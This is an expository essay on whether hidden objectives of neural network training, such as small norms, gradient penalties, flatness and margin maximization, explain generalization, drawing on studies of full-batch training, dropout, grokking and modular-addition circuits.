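Training a ReLU neuron in very many dimensions provably ends close to the zero-loss solution with the smallest norm. That leaves open whether the small norm helps bring training there or helps the model work on new data. To test this, researchers can remove the feature of training that supposedly creates the hidden objective, such as mini-batch noise, add the objective to the loss as an explicit penalty, and train again.

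In the regression example with inputs (1, 2) and desired output 5, a very small penalty on the sum of squared weights can replace starting the weights at zero almost exactly, because training with the penalty ends very close to (1, 2) from any start. In a deep network, a penalty may recover the same solution or only the same performance. Two classifiers that each label 95.7% of images correctly can disagree on up to 8.6% of images if they make their mistakes on different ones. Matching accuracy therefore shows that the penalty is as useful as the feature it replaced, but matching weights or predictions are better evidence that it describes what that feature did.

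The objective can play three roles. It is a cause if changing it changes the outcome, a predictor if we can use it to tell the outcome in advance, and a summary if it only describes weights that training has already reached.

### Adding the gradient penalty by hand

Finite steps make gradient descent behave approximately as if the loss included the penalty (h/4)|∇L|², where h is the step size. Barrett and Dherin tested whether this term can improve performance by adding μ|∇L|² to the loss, with a freely chosen strength μ. They call this a control study because, if the explicit penalty had not helped, their claim that the implicit one does would have been in doubt. When they trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, the explicit penalty raised test accuracy by more than 12%. In the two-weight model, training with a large μ ended at small weights in the flattest region of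 the zero-loss curve. To reach that region from the same starting points, plain gradient descent would have needed steps so large that it diverged.

The penalty can therefore cause better performance. But because μ is a free parameter, the experiment doesn't show that the amount supplied by ordinary steps, h/4, explains their effect. We can check whether it does in the two-weight model, whose loss is ½(ab − 1)². The table compares gradient descent on this loss with gradient flow on the loss plus (h/4)|∇L|², both starting from (2, 0). Each entry is the final value of a² + b², which is 4.47 for gradient flow without a penalty.

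| Step size h | Gradient descent | Gradient flow with the explicit penalty | Share of the reduction recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.42 | 4.44 | 66% |
| 0.2 | 4.32 | 4.41 | 42% |
| 0.4 | 3.65 | 4.37 | 12% |

A stronger penalty doesn't close the gap at a step size of 0.4. Even if μ grows without limit, the sum falls only to 4.25. Gradient descent with this step size jumps across the zero-loss curve and back several times before it settles, whereas gradient flow cannot cross it. The penalty is a good substitute for finite steps only when the steps are small, and small steps have little effect.

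### Removing the noise of mini-batches

Many researchers have credited the noise in SGD with the good performance of neural networks. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested this by training a ResNet-18 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at every step and comparing it with a well-tuned SGD run that used batches of 128. Both runs had an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights. The table shows accuracy on held-out images as they changed the full-batch run, with each row keeping the changes above it.

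| Training | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| More steps and a gentler step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty and doubled step size | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Gradient clipping shortens the gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit, here 0.25, so that no single step is too large. The penalty, which Smith and colleagues derived for mini-batches, is the average squared length of the gradients on separate blocks of images. Geiping and colleagues kept the blocks fixed throughout training, so the penalty added no randomness.

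The longer schedule and the clipping closed about nine-tenths of the 20-point gap. The full-batch run then reached a training loss similar to SGD's, so the remaining gap was in accuracy on new images. Adding the penalty and the changes that came with it raised that accuracy from 93.85% to 95.68%. Doubling the step size without the penalty slightly lowered it, to 93.75%, while the penalty without the doubling raised it to 94.70%. The hidden objective is thus a plausible cause of the last two points, but most of SGD's advantage over the untuned full-batch run came from easier optimization.

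Geiping and colleagues also added the penalty to SGD, which raised its accuracy only to 95.81%, a change within the variation between runs. They conclude that SGD already has the effect the penalty provides. But they would have seen the same result if this network couldn't do much better than 96% on these images, so the result supports their conclusion but doesn't establish it.

Full-batch training still involved some randomness from flipping and shifting the images. Without flips and shifts, the full-batch recipe reached 89.17% accuracy, compared with 84.32% for SGD with its original settings and 90.07% for SGD with a better step size. When Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of each image before training and kept them fixed, the full-batch recipe reached 95.11% and SGD 95.20%. The recipe also matched or beat SGD on three other networks without retuning.

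These results refute the claim that noise is necessary for good performance on this task. Adding simple random noise to the full-batch gradient did not help much, with accuracy of 79.25% for one kind of noise and 61.41% for another. But the evidence consists of accuracy figures and plots in which the loss is similarly flat around both solutions, so it shows that full-batch training recovered SGD's performance, not that it found the same solution. The penalty also differed from the one Smith and colleagues' formula assigns to the SGD run. Its strength was a quarter of the full-batch step size, which peaked at 0.8, while SGD's step size peaked at 0.1.

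### Estimating the penalty from the trained weights

Barrett and Dherin and Geiping and colleagues started from a penalty that theorists had derived. Rudoler and colleagues start from the trained weights and look for the penalty. They assume that the weights minimize the loss L plus an unknown penalty R, so at the trained weights the two gradients cancel:

∇R = −∇L.

Within a family of penalties, Rudoler and colleagues choose the strengths that make the squared length of ∇L + ∇R as small as possible. They score the fit by

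R² = 1 − |∇L + ∇R|² / |∇L|²,

which is 1 when the two gradients cancel exactly and 0 when the penalty does no better than none. The name comes from the usual measure of fit in statistics and has nothing to do with the penalty R.

They first tried the method on ReLU networks trained with two known penalties, one on the squares of the weights and one on their absolute values. It accurately recovered the strengths of both penalties when these were intermediate. Very weak penalties changed the weights too little for the method to estimate their strengths accurately, and very strong ones pushed most weights so close to zero that the two penalties had nearly the same effect.

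Early stopping was the first test on a penalty that nobody had added. The test used linear regression with ten weights, where theorists had already proved that the weights after t steps exactly minimize the loss plus a quadratic penalty. We can calculate the penalty's 55 coefficients from the inputs, the step size and t. One run gives only ten equations, one per weight, so Rudoler and colleagues combined runs on datasets with the same inputs but different outputs, and recovered all the coefficients. Because we can calculate this hidden objective before training, we can use it to predict the trained weights.

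They then used a single run to fit a simpler penalty, with one strength per weight, that differed from the penalty in the theorem. When they retrained with this penalty instead of early stopping, they got exactly the same weights. Recovering the solution is the stronger of the two outcomes, and they did it with the wrong objective.

The earlier two-weight case, with the loss ½(w₁ − 1)² + 2(w₂ − 1)² and training stopped at t = 1, shows how this can happen. The loss plus the correct penalty, ½(0.582w₁² + 0.075w₂²), is lowest at the final weights, (0.632, 0.982). The same is true of the penalty

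1.64(0.368w₁ + 0.073w₂)²,

because it has the same gradient there. To distinguish them, we have to change the data. If the loss becomes ½(w₁ − 2)² + 2(w₂ − 1)², gradient flow reaches w₁ = 1.26 at t = 1. The correct penalty again gives 1.26, but the other gives 1.33.

Rudoler and colleagues acknowledge that matching weights show early stopping and the penalty are equivalent on the training data, but do not show that training used the penalty. More generally, they write, an estimated penalty may "rationalize or reproduce the trained weights" without being the true one. Similarly, an electric heater can reproduce the temperature a room reached from sunshine alone.

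Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step, was a harder test. For linear models, theorists have shown that it resembles a penalty on squared weights whose strength depends on the data. Rudoler and colleagues trained 480 ReLU networks on MNIST with different amounts of dropout and fitted a penalty λ|w|², with the same strength for all weights. The R² scores were low, so this penalty accounted for little of the remaining gradient.

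They retrained ten of these networks from the same initial weights without dropout, using either the fitted penalty or no penalty.

| Training | Median test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dropout | 98.345% |
| No dropout, no penalty | 97.86% |
| No dropout, fitted penalty | 97.85% |

All the networks classified every training image correctly, but for each of the ten sets of initial weights, the penalized network did worse on the test images than its dropout counterpart. The two kinds of network classified about 1.7% of test images differently. Training with the fitted penalty reproduced neither the solution nor the performance of dropout training, so the penalty is at most a partial summary of where dropout training ended.

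This failure does not show that dropout has no hidden objective. The fitted strengths were around one billionth because Rudoler and colleagues trained the networks until the loss had nearly stopped falling, which left little gradient to match. In the regression example, the gradient of the loss is exactly zero at (1, 2), so the best-fitting strength for the sum of squares is also zero, even though training that starts from zero reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Matching gradients at the end of training can show why training stopped short of the lowest loss, but not why it reached one perfect fit rather than another.

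Gradients along the path contain more information. Rudoler and colleagues also estimated the strength of Barrett and Dherin's penalty from the difference between single steps of gradient descent and a precise approximation of gradient flow. They compared the estimates with the theoretical value, h/4, and describe this as a check on their method, not as proof that the penalty explains test accuracy.

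### Can the objective account for success on new data?

Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, asked whether implicit bias explains success on new data. They studied stochastic convex optimization, where theorists already knew that SGD does well. Each example defines a convex function of the weights. The learner sees only T examples but must find weights that make the average of these functions low over all possible examples. SGD uses each example once and returns the average of the weights along its path. With a suitable step size, its expected excess error is at most Bρ/√T, where B limits the length of the weights and ρ limits the steepness of the functions. If B and ρ are both 1, the expected excess after 10,000 examples is at most 0.01.

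Minimizing the sample loss alone can fail badly in this setting, but adding a suitable penalty makes it succeed, so it would be natural to credit SGD's success to a hidden objective.

Dauber and colleagues first rule out a fixed objective, meaning one that is the same for every problem. In one problem, the loss is half the squared distance to the half-line of points (α, 1) with α ≥ 0, where the squared length of a vector (u₁, u₂) is defined as u₁² + u₁u₂ + u₂². Starting from (0, 0), the weights move up and to the right, then straight up, and with infinitely small steps they end at about (0.19, 1). The nearest zero-loss point by ordinary distance is (0, 1). If the loss is instead half the ordinary squared distance to the whole line, the weights end at (0, 1). Both endpoints have zero loss in both problems, but training reaches a different one in each, so a fixed objective would have to rate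 them equally, as in the overlaps that Zhang and colleagues found. By rotating and adjusting the half-line, Dauber and colleagues extend this result to every objective that meets a few mild conditions.

They then allow the objective to depend on the problem, though not on the particular sample. In their construction, the weights are grouped into many pairs, and each example affects one pair. A coin toss decides which of two functions the example is, and so which of two directions it pushes its pair. Both functions have the same loss at either resulting position. With 10,000 pairs and a step size of 0.01, each coin toss moves the result by about 0.01, and together they can put two runs about 1 apart, since √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. Two samples from the same problem therefore lead SGD to distant solutions with the same loss, and a strongly convex objective cannot favor both.

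An objective that permits ties could still rate all these solutions equally. Dauber and colleagues note that some implicit bias always exists in this weak sense, so they ask whether it explains anything. Given an objective r, they take the set of all weights whose loss on the sample and value of r are both no higher than SGD's. If r explained SGD's success, any of these weights should also do well on new examples. They prove that for some problems, whatever r is, the set is too large with probability at least 1/10. It is so large that, on some other convex problem, a member could fit twice as many examples perfectly and still have a higher error on new ones.

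In these problems, the objective at best summarizes SGD's output. SGD does well, but we can't predict that from its low loss and low value of r. The guaranteed excess error is only a few hundred-thousandths at the largest step size the theorem covers, but it does not shrink as the number of examples grows.

A defender of hidden objectives can object that Dauber and colleagues require the set to be safe on every convex problem, when the objective might explain success in combination with facts about the actual data. They acknowledge that with the right objective, every member of the set might do well on a specific problem. The margin bound for linear classifiers works this way, since it guarantees low error only when the data permit a wide margin. Dauber and colleagues' result also requires about as many weights as examples, up to a constant factor. When there are many more examples than weights,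 confining the weights to a ball guarantees good performance and so explains it.

### Good solutions without gradient descent

If other ways of finding zero-loss solutions also produce good networks, the hidden objective of gradient descent isn't necessary for good performance. Chiang and colleagues argued in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2022) that one can explain networks' success on new data without the implicit bias of gradient descent. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) had already looked to the loss surface for the main explanation, and credited explicit and implicit regularizers with only small differences between solutions that were all good. Geiping and colleagues similarly found that the penalty added about two points of accuracy to a network that already reached 94%.

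The regression example shows how this could work. Suppose we draw the two weights at random from a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1 and keep only the draws that fit the training example almost exactly. The kept weights lie along the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, and their average is (1, 2), the same solution that gradient descent reaches from zero. This procedure uses no gradient, so the preference for small weights comes from the distribution of the draws. In a network, a preference for simple functions could also come from the parametrization, if more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complicated ones.

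But the random search finds (1, 2) only on average. For the new input (1, 0), gradient descent from zero always outputs 1, while the outputs of the kept draws vary around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.9. So even here gradient descent adds something, because it reaches the center of the distribution every time. Whether this matters in real networks depends on how much randomly found solutions differ on new data.

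*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies the question in its title theoretically, and *Deep lifts* (2026) claims that networks can do well on new data "even with the dumbest optimizer". If that claim holds up, gradient descent's bias isn't necessary for good performance. The bias might still contribute when designers do use gradient descent, just as sunshine can help warm a room that has other sources of heat.

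### Flatness

The most popular hidden objective for deep networks is flatness, or low sharpness. Finite step sizes and label noise can both push training toward flat solutions, which many researchers have suggested do better on new data.

Some evidence supports flatness as a predictor of performance on new data. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) describes a large 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues, who compared more than 40 measures of a network's complexity and found measures of sharpness among the best predictors. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced a training method that deliberately lowers both the loss and its sharpness, and reported better performance on new data across a range of models. Like the evidence from Barrett and Dherin's explicit penalty, this result comes from changing the training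 procedure, so it is stronger than a correlation.

However, different weights can compute the same function and still differ in sharpness. In the two-weight model, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both multiply the input by 1, but the largest curvature of the loss is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second. Sharpness measured this way therefore can't be what makes a function good. Researchers have proposed measures that don't change when the weights are rescaled like this, and adaptive sharpness is the best known.

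*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested such measures mostly on transformers. Sharpness did not track performance on new data well, but it did track settings such as the step size, which helped or hurt performance depending on the experiment. In several cases, sharper solutions did better on data of a different kind from the training data. If the step size affects both sharpness and performance, the two can move together in one set of experiments and in opposite directions in another, without either causing the other.

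Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, examined separately whether flat solutions do well on new data and whether algorithms that minimize sharpness reach solutions that do. They found three situations in two-layer ReLU networks. In the first, flat solutions provably do well. In the second, some of the flattest solutions do badly, and the algorithms do badly too. In the third, some of the flattest solutions do badly, but the algorithms still reach solutions that do well.

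This last situation is the most damaging to flatness as an explanation. The flattest solutions include both good and bad ones, so a preference for flatness cannot explain why the algorithm reaches a good one. Something else about the algorithm or the starting point must determine which one it reaches, as the starting point does among the zero-loss solutions in linear regression. The hidden objective was supposed to explain why the algorithm reaches one solution rather than another, but it leaves the same kind of question open among the flattest solutions.

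Wen and colleagues conclude that the link between sharpness and performance depends on the data and the architecture. Even where lowering sharpness improves performance, a designer can't rely on sharpness alone to predict which of two networks will perform better.

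## Third test: can a hidden objective explain a particular learned mechanism?

Flatness and small norms are properties of a whole network, whereas biologists usually explain particular structures, such as an eye or a wing. A hidden objective would give a similar kind of explanation if we could derive from it the mechanism that a network uses for a task. Theorists have done this for addition modulo a prime, where researchers had already worked out the mechanism that networks learn.

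### Adding on a circle

Addition modulo p means adding two numbers and subtracting p if the result is p or more, so with p = 7, 3 + 5 gives 1. A network receives the numbers a and b, scores each possible answer c, and answers with the highest-scoring one. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer with p = 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted the training pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

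Nanda and colleagues then worked out the mechanism from the weights. The network represents a number a by the waves cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p) for a few whole numbers k, called frequencies. Each frequency arranges the numbers around a circle. The network multiplies the waves for a by those for b and combines the products with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which amounts to adding the two angles. The score for c is a weighted sum, over the frequencies, of

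cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

This equals 1 at the right answer and less everywhere else. The table gives the scores for 3 + 5 with p = 7.

| Frequencies | Right answer (1) | 0 and 2 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| k = 1, 2 and 3, added together | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the neighbors of the right answer score almost as high as the right answer. Waves of different frequencies peak together only at the right answer, so adding them widens the gap.

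The transformer used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing any one of these from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. These tests are better evidence for the mechanism than the wave patterns in the weights alone, because they changed the network's computation.

### Deriving the waves from the margin

A network could also fit the data with a lookup table that stores the answer to each pair. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explained why training reaches waves instead, for a simpler network with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron, with weights u, v and w, computes (u_a + v_b)² and adds w_c times the result to the score for c. The margin is the smallest gap, over all pairs, between the score of the right answer and the highest wrong score.

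As in linear classification, we can compare margins only between weights of the same size. Morwani and colleagues measured size by the L2,3 norm, which cubes the length of each neuron's weight vector, adds the cubes and takes the cube root. They proved that if the training data include all p² pairs and the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, then in every network with the widest margin, the weights u, v and w of each active neuron are waves of the same frequency. They also proved that every such network uses each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies in at least one neuron.

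The proof starts from the average gap over all pairs and all wrong answers. A neuron's contribution to this average is proportional to a sum over frequencies, where each term is the product of the strengths of u, v and w at that frequency. If a neuron divides a fixed sum of squared weights equally between two frequencies instead of using one, each strength falls by a factor of √2. Each product then falls by a factor of 2√2, and the two products add up to only 71% of the original. A neuron therefore contributes most when it uses one frequency.

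The smallest gap cannot exceed the average gap, and it equals the average only when all the gaps are equal. With the single frequency in the table, the gaps range from 0.38 to 1.90 and average 1.17. With all three frequencies, every gap is 3.5, or 1.17 per frequency. Only an equal mixture of all the frequencies makes all the gaps equal, so the widest margin requires all of them.

Morwani and colleagues also constructed a lookup table with two neurons for each pair. It answers every pair correctly, and its weights are spread evenly over all frequencies. Even with its weights scaled as favorably as possible, its margin for p = 71 is about a sixth of the wave network's. The margin therefore distinguishes between two networks that fit the data perfectly.

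Their trained networks matched the prediction closely. For p = 71, they trained a network of 500 neurons with gradient descent and a small penalty on the L2,3 norm. The margin approached its theoretical maximum, almost all the power of each neuron's input weights ended up at one frequency, and the neurons were spread nearly evenly over the frequencies. A ReLU network trained with an ordinary penalty on squared weights matched less closely, with about 90% of a typical neuron's power at its main frequency. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) models ReLU networks with square waves as well as cosines, and a square wave has about 81% of its power at its main frequency.

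Morwani and colleagues used the same method to derive the weights of networks that learn parity (whether the number of −1s among certain inputs is odd or even) or the composition of permutations. This is the vindicator's most detailed case. The margin is defined the same way for every task, and maximizing it yields the form of individual neurons' weights as well as the size of the whole network.

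### A penalty that the designer added

To explain trained networks this way, we also need a reason why training would widen the margin. Morwani and colleagues rely on a theorem by Wei and colleagues about the loss plus a penalty, λ times a power of the norm. As λ shrinks toward zero, the margin at the global minimum of this sum approaches its maximum, but the theorem doesn't show that gradient descent finds that minimum. In one appendix, Morwani and colleagues credit the "implicit bias of gradient descent", but their theorem and experiments rely on an explicit penalty. Without one, the general result for homogeneous networks guarantees only a stationary point of the margin problem, and it uses the ordinary length of the weights instead of the L2,3 norm.

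Nanda and colleagues also used an explicit regularizer, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Their networks never grokked this task without some regularization. Dropout worked in place of weight decay at two of the three strengths they tried, but a penalty on the absolute values of the weights never did. They suggest this penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, whereas the wave mechanism needs many.

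Their main network went through three phases. It memorized the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes through the data. From then until about pass 9,400, the training loss barely changed while the sum of squared weights fell and the wave mechanism grew. By pass 14,000, the remains of the memorized solution had largely disappeared and accuracy on unseen pairs had jumped. As in the regression example with a small penalty, training fitted the data first and shrank the weights afterwards.

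This weakens the by-product view in this case. Small weights brought no benefit in the earlier examples, but here the designer penalized large ones, so replacing a lookup table with waves lowered the quantity that training minimized. It is therefore reasonable to explain the change by selection, but the objective is not hidden. Nanda and colleagues mention one possible exception. Thilak and colleagues argue that grokking can occur without explicit regularization because instabilities in the optimizer act as a regularizer.

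The training rule also affects the details of the mechanism, even when the task is the same. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares networks trained on addition modulo 31 with two learning rules. Networks trained with either rule relied on their leading frequencies, since keeping those preserved more accuracy than keeping randomly chosen ones. But networks trained with one of the rules spread this reliance over more frequencies.

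### How many waves, and which ones

The theorem requires all 56 frequencies for p = 113, while Nanda and colleagues' main network used five. Their other networks that were trained with weight decay and succeeded on unseen pairs used two to five. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same divide in earlier work, where simple one-layer networks used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers and one-layer transformers used far fewer. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found sparse frequencies in networks that process their inputs in sequence.

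Neural collapse, another theory of optimal solutions, is wrong in a similar way. It predicts that the network's representations of the p answers will be equally far apart, which takes p − 1 dimensions. Using all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, with one sine and one cosine each, takes the same number. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that studies of modular addition keep finding two-dimensional circles instead.

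These results don't contradict the theorem, which covers neither transformers nor recurrent networks. The choice of norm may explain part of the discrepancy. Suppose one simple quadratic network uses all 56 frequencies and another uses only the transformer's five, with equal weight and the same number of neurons for each frequency. With the L2,3 norm held fixed, the five-frequency network has only about 48% of the other's margin. If we fix the ordinary length of the weights instead, its margin is about 60% wider than the other's. This is because a neuron's output depends on the cube of its size, so spreading the same sum of squares over 11.2 times as many neurons divides the 56-frequency network's scores by √11.2, or about 3.3.

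Morwani and colleagues chose the L2,3 norm partly because it makes the proof work, since under it they could combine neurons in any proportions without reducing the average gap. So whether the widest margin requires all the frequencies depends on which measure of size the designer or theorist selects. The ordinary length of the weight vector has the same property for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and their ReLU network did use all the frequencies. A transformer multiplies more layers of weights together, so the same reasoning suggests that weight decay would favor fewer frequencies there. The argument is rough, because a transformer's scores don't scale with its weights in such a simple way.

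The margin also can't explain why the transformer used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we double every number modulo 113, all the sums remain correct, but the frequencies become 28, 43, 31, 29 and 9. When the training data include all pairs, relabeling the weights this way changes neither their size nor the margin. Four other runs, differing only in random seed, each used a different combination of three or four frequencies. Like Gould and Lewontin's snails, these networks ended with similar mechanisms whose details depended on where they started.

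*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that accuracy doesn't determine the frequencies either. A two-layer ReLU network with any nonzero frequencies and random phases (the positions at which the waves start) gives the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows.

Researchers who follow training step by step have begun to address why a given run ends with its particular frequencies, which the margin does not determine. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) studies a quadratic network whose input is a mixture of three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves one at a time, strongest first. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes how the frequencies in each neuron's weights fade during training until only one remains. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026)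 explains this by a "lottery ticket" mechanism. In general, the idea is that a random start contains many partial mechanisms, and training strengthens those that happen to be useful.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can also differ in how they combine their waves. They call Nanda and colleagues' mechanism the Clock, because it adds angles. Another mechanism, the Pizza, instead averages the two numbers' positions on the circle.

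A 12-hour clock shows how this works. The pairs 3 + 3, 2 + 4 and 1 + 5 all give 6, and their midpoints all lie toward 3 o'clock. The pair 8 + 10 also gives 6, and its midpoint lies toward 9 o'clock, on the same line through the center. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line on which the midpoint falls. But 12 + 6 and 1 + 7 have different sums, and both have their midpoint at the center. Scores in the Pizza therefore contain the factor |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which falls from 1 for 3 + 3 to 0.5 for 1 + 5 and 0 for 12 + 6.

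Networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers on opposite sides of one circle can be close together on another. One Pizza network was correct on 32.8% of pairs with a single circle and on every pair with all six.

Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with p = 59 and varied the attention rate, which controls how much of the attention mechanism remains active. Attention lets a transformer weight its inputs differently for each pair. Among networks with circular representations, most of those with a high rate learned the Clock, and most of those with a low rate learned the Pizza. In wider networks, the switch happened at a higher rate. Both mechanisms were perfectly accurate. Zhong and colleagues explain that the Clock has to multiply the two inputs, which attention can do, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute.

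Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had circular representations. The share was about 10% with two layers, 12% with three and 6% with four. In the other networks, Zhong and colleagues found arrangements such as lines and three-dimensional curves. Their test for circularity was strict, so some of these networks may have used waves in a less tidy form, but the variety is still a problem for the claim that one objective leads to one mechanism.

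A vindicator can reply that the architecture is one of the constraints in an optimality model. Changing the attention rate changes which networks are available, so the optimum may change too, just as the best way to move differs between a fish and a bird. This is a reasonable reply about the switch between Clock and Pizza. To support it, a vindicator would have to calculate the widest margin at each attention rate and show that the best mechanism switches where the trained networks do. The reply doesn't cover differences between runs of the same architecture, because their constraints are the same.

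The vindicator could also describe the mechanisms more coarsely. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that Clocks and Pizzas share one abstract algorithm, so perhaps the objective explains the algorithm and the architecture explains how the network carries it out. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) still describes a real difference between them, since adding the two numbers' positions is linear in the network's representations of them, while adding their angles is not. A coarser description makes the objective's prediction correct more often but leaves more of the mechanism unexplained.

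Some parts of the Pizza network are easier to explain by their history. Three of its six circles gave 16.7% accuracy on their own, while the other three gave 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the weak circles formed early in training to correct the errors of the strong ones, and that weight decay later made them nearly redundant. If this untested conjecture is right, the weak circles are vestiges of the kind Saphra warned about.

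### What the circuit is for

The margin explains why training ended with waves rather than a lookup table, which in Novick's terms is one why-question. The vindicator partly succeeds, because this explanation concerns the form of the mechanism. The defender of the second view can point out that the particular frequencies depend on the course of training. The by-product view has less support here than in linear regression, because the penalty made small weights beneficial during training, but the architecture still helps explain why some networks have the Clock and others the Pizza.

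None of this shows what the circuit is for. Knowing that a bone is the lightest one that can bear a certain load doesn't tell us whether it belongs to a wing or a leg. Morwani and colleagues derived wave-shaped weights for modular addition and quite different weights for parity from the same objective, so the objective is not what makes one circuit an adder. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) uses maximum-margin weights as a "normative solution our model should learn" for another task, working out the order of two items from the order of others, but it has to fix the task before it can calculate the weights. The circuit is for adding because it computes a + b and that lowers the loss, as Nanda and colleagues showed by removing its frequencies.

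A wide margin doesn't even guarantee that the network adds. A lookup table has to store only the pairs in the training data, so its margin grows as the data shrink. The wave network in Morwani and colleagues' theorem has the same margin on every pair, so its margin doesn't depend on the amount of data. For p = 113, the two margins are equal when the training data contain about 1,680 pairs, or 13% of the total. With fewer pairs, the lookup table has the wider margin, although it gives no answer for pairs outside the training data. This calculation is only a rough guide to Nanda and colleagues' transformers, but they behaved similarly. They learned to add when trained on 30% of the pairs, but with 10% or 20% they were still failing on unseen pairs after 40,000 passes through the data.
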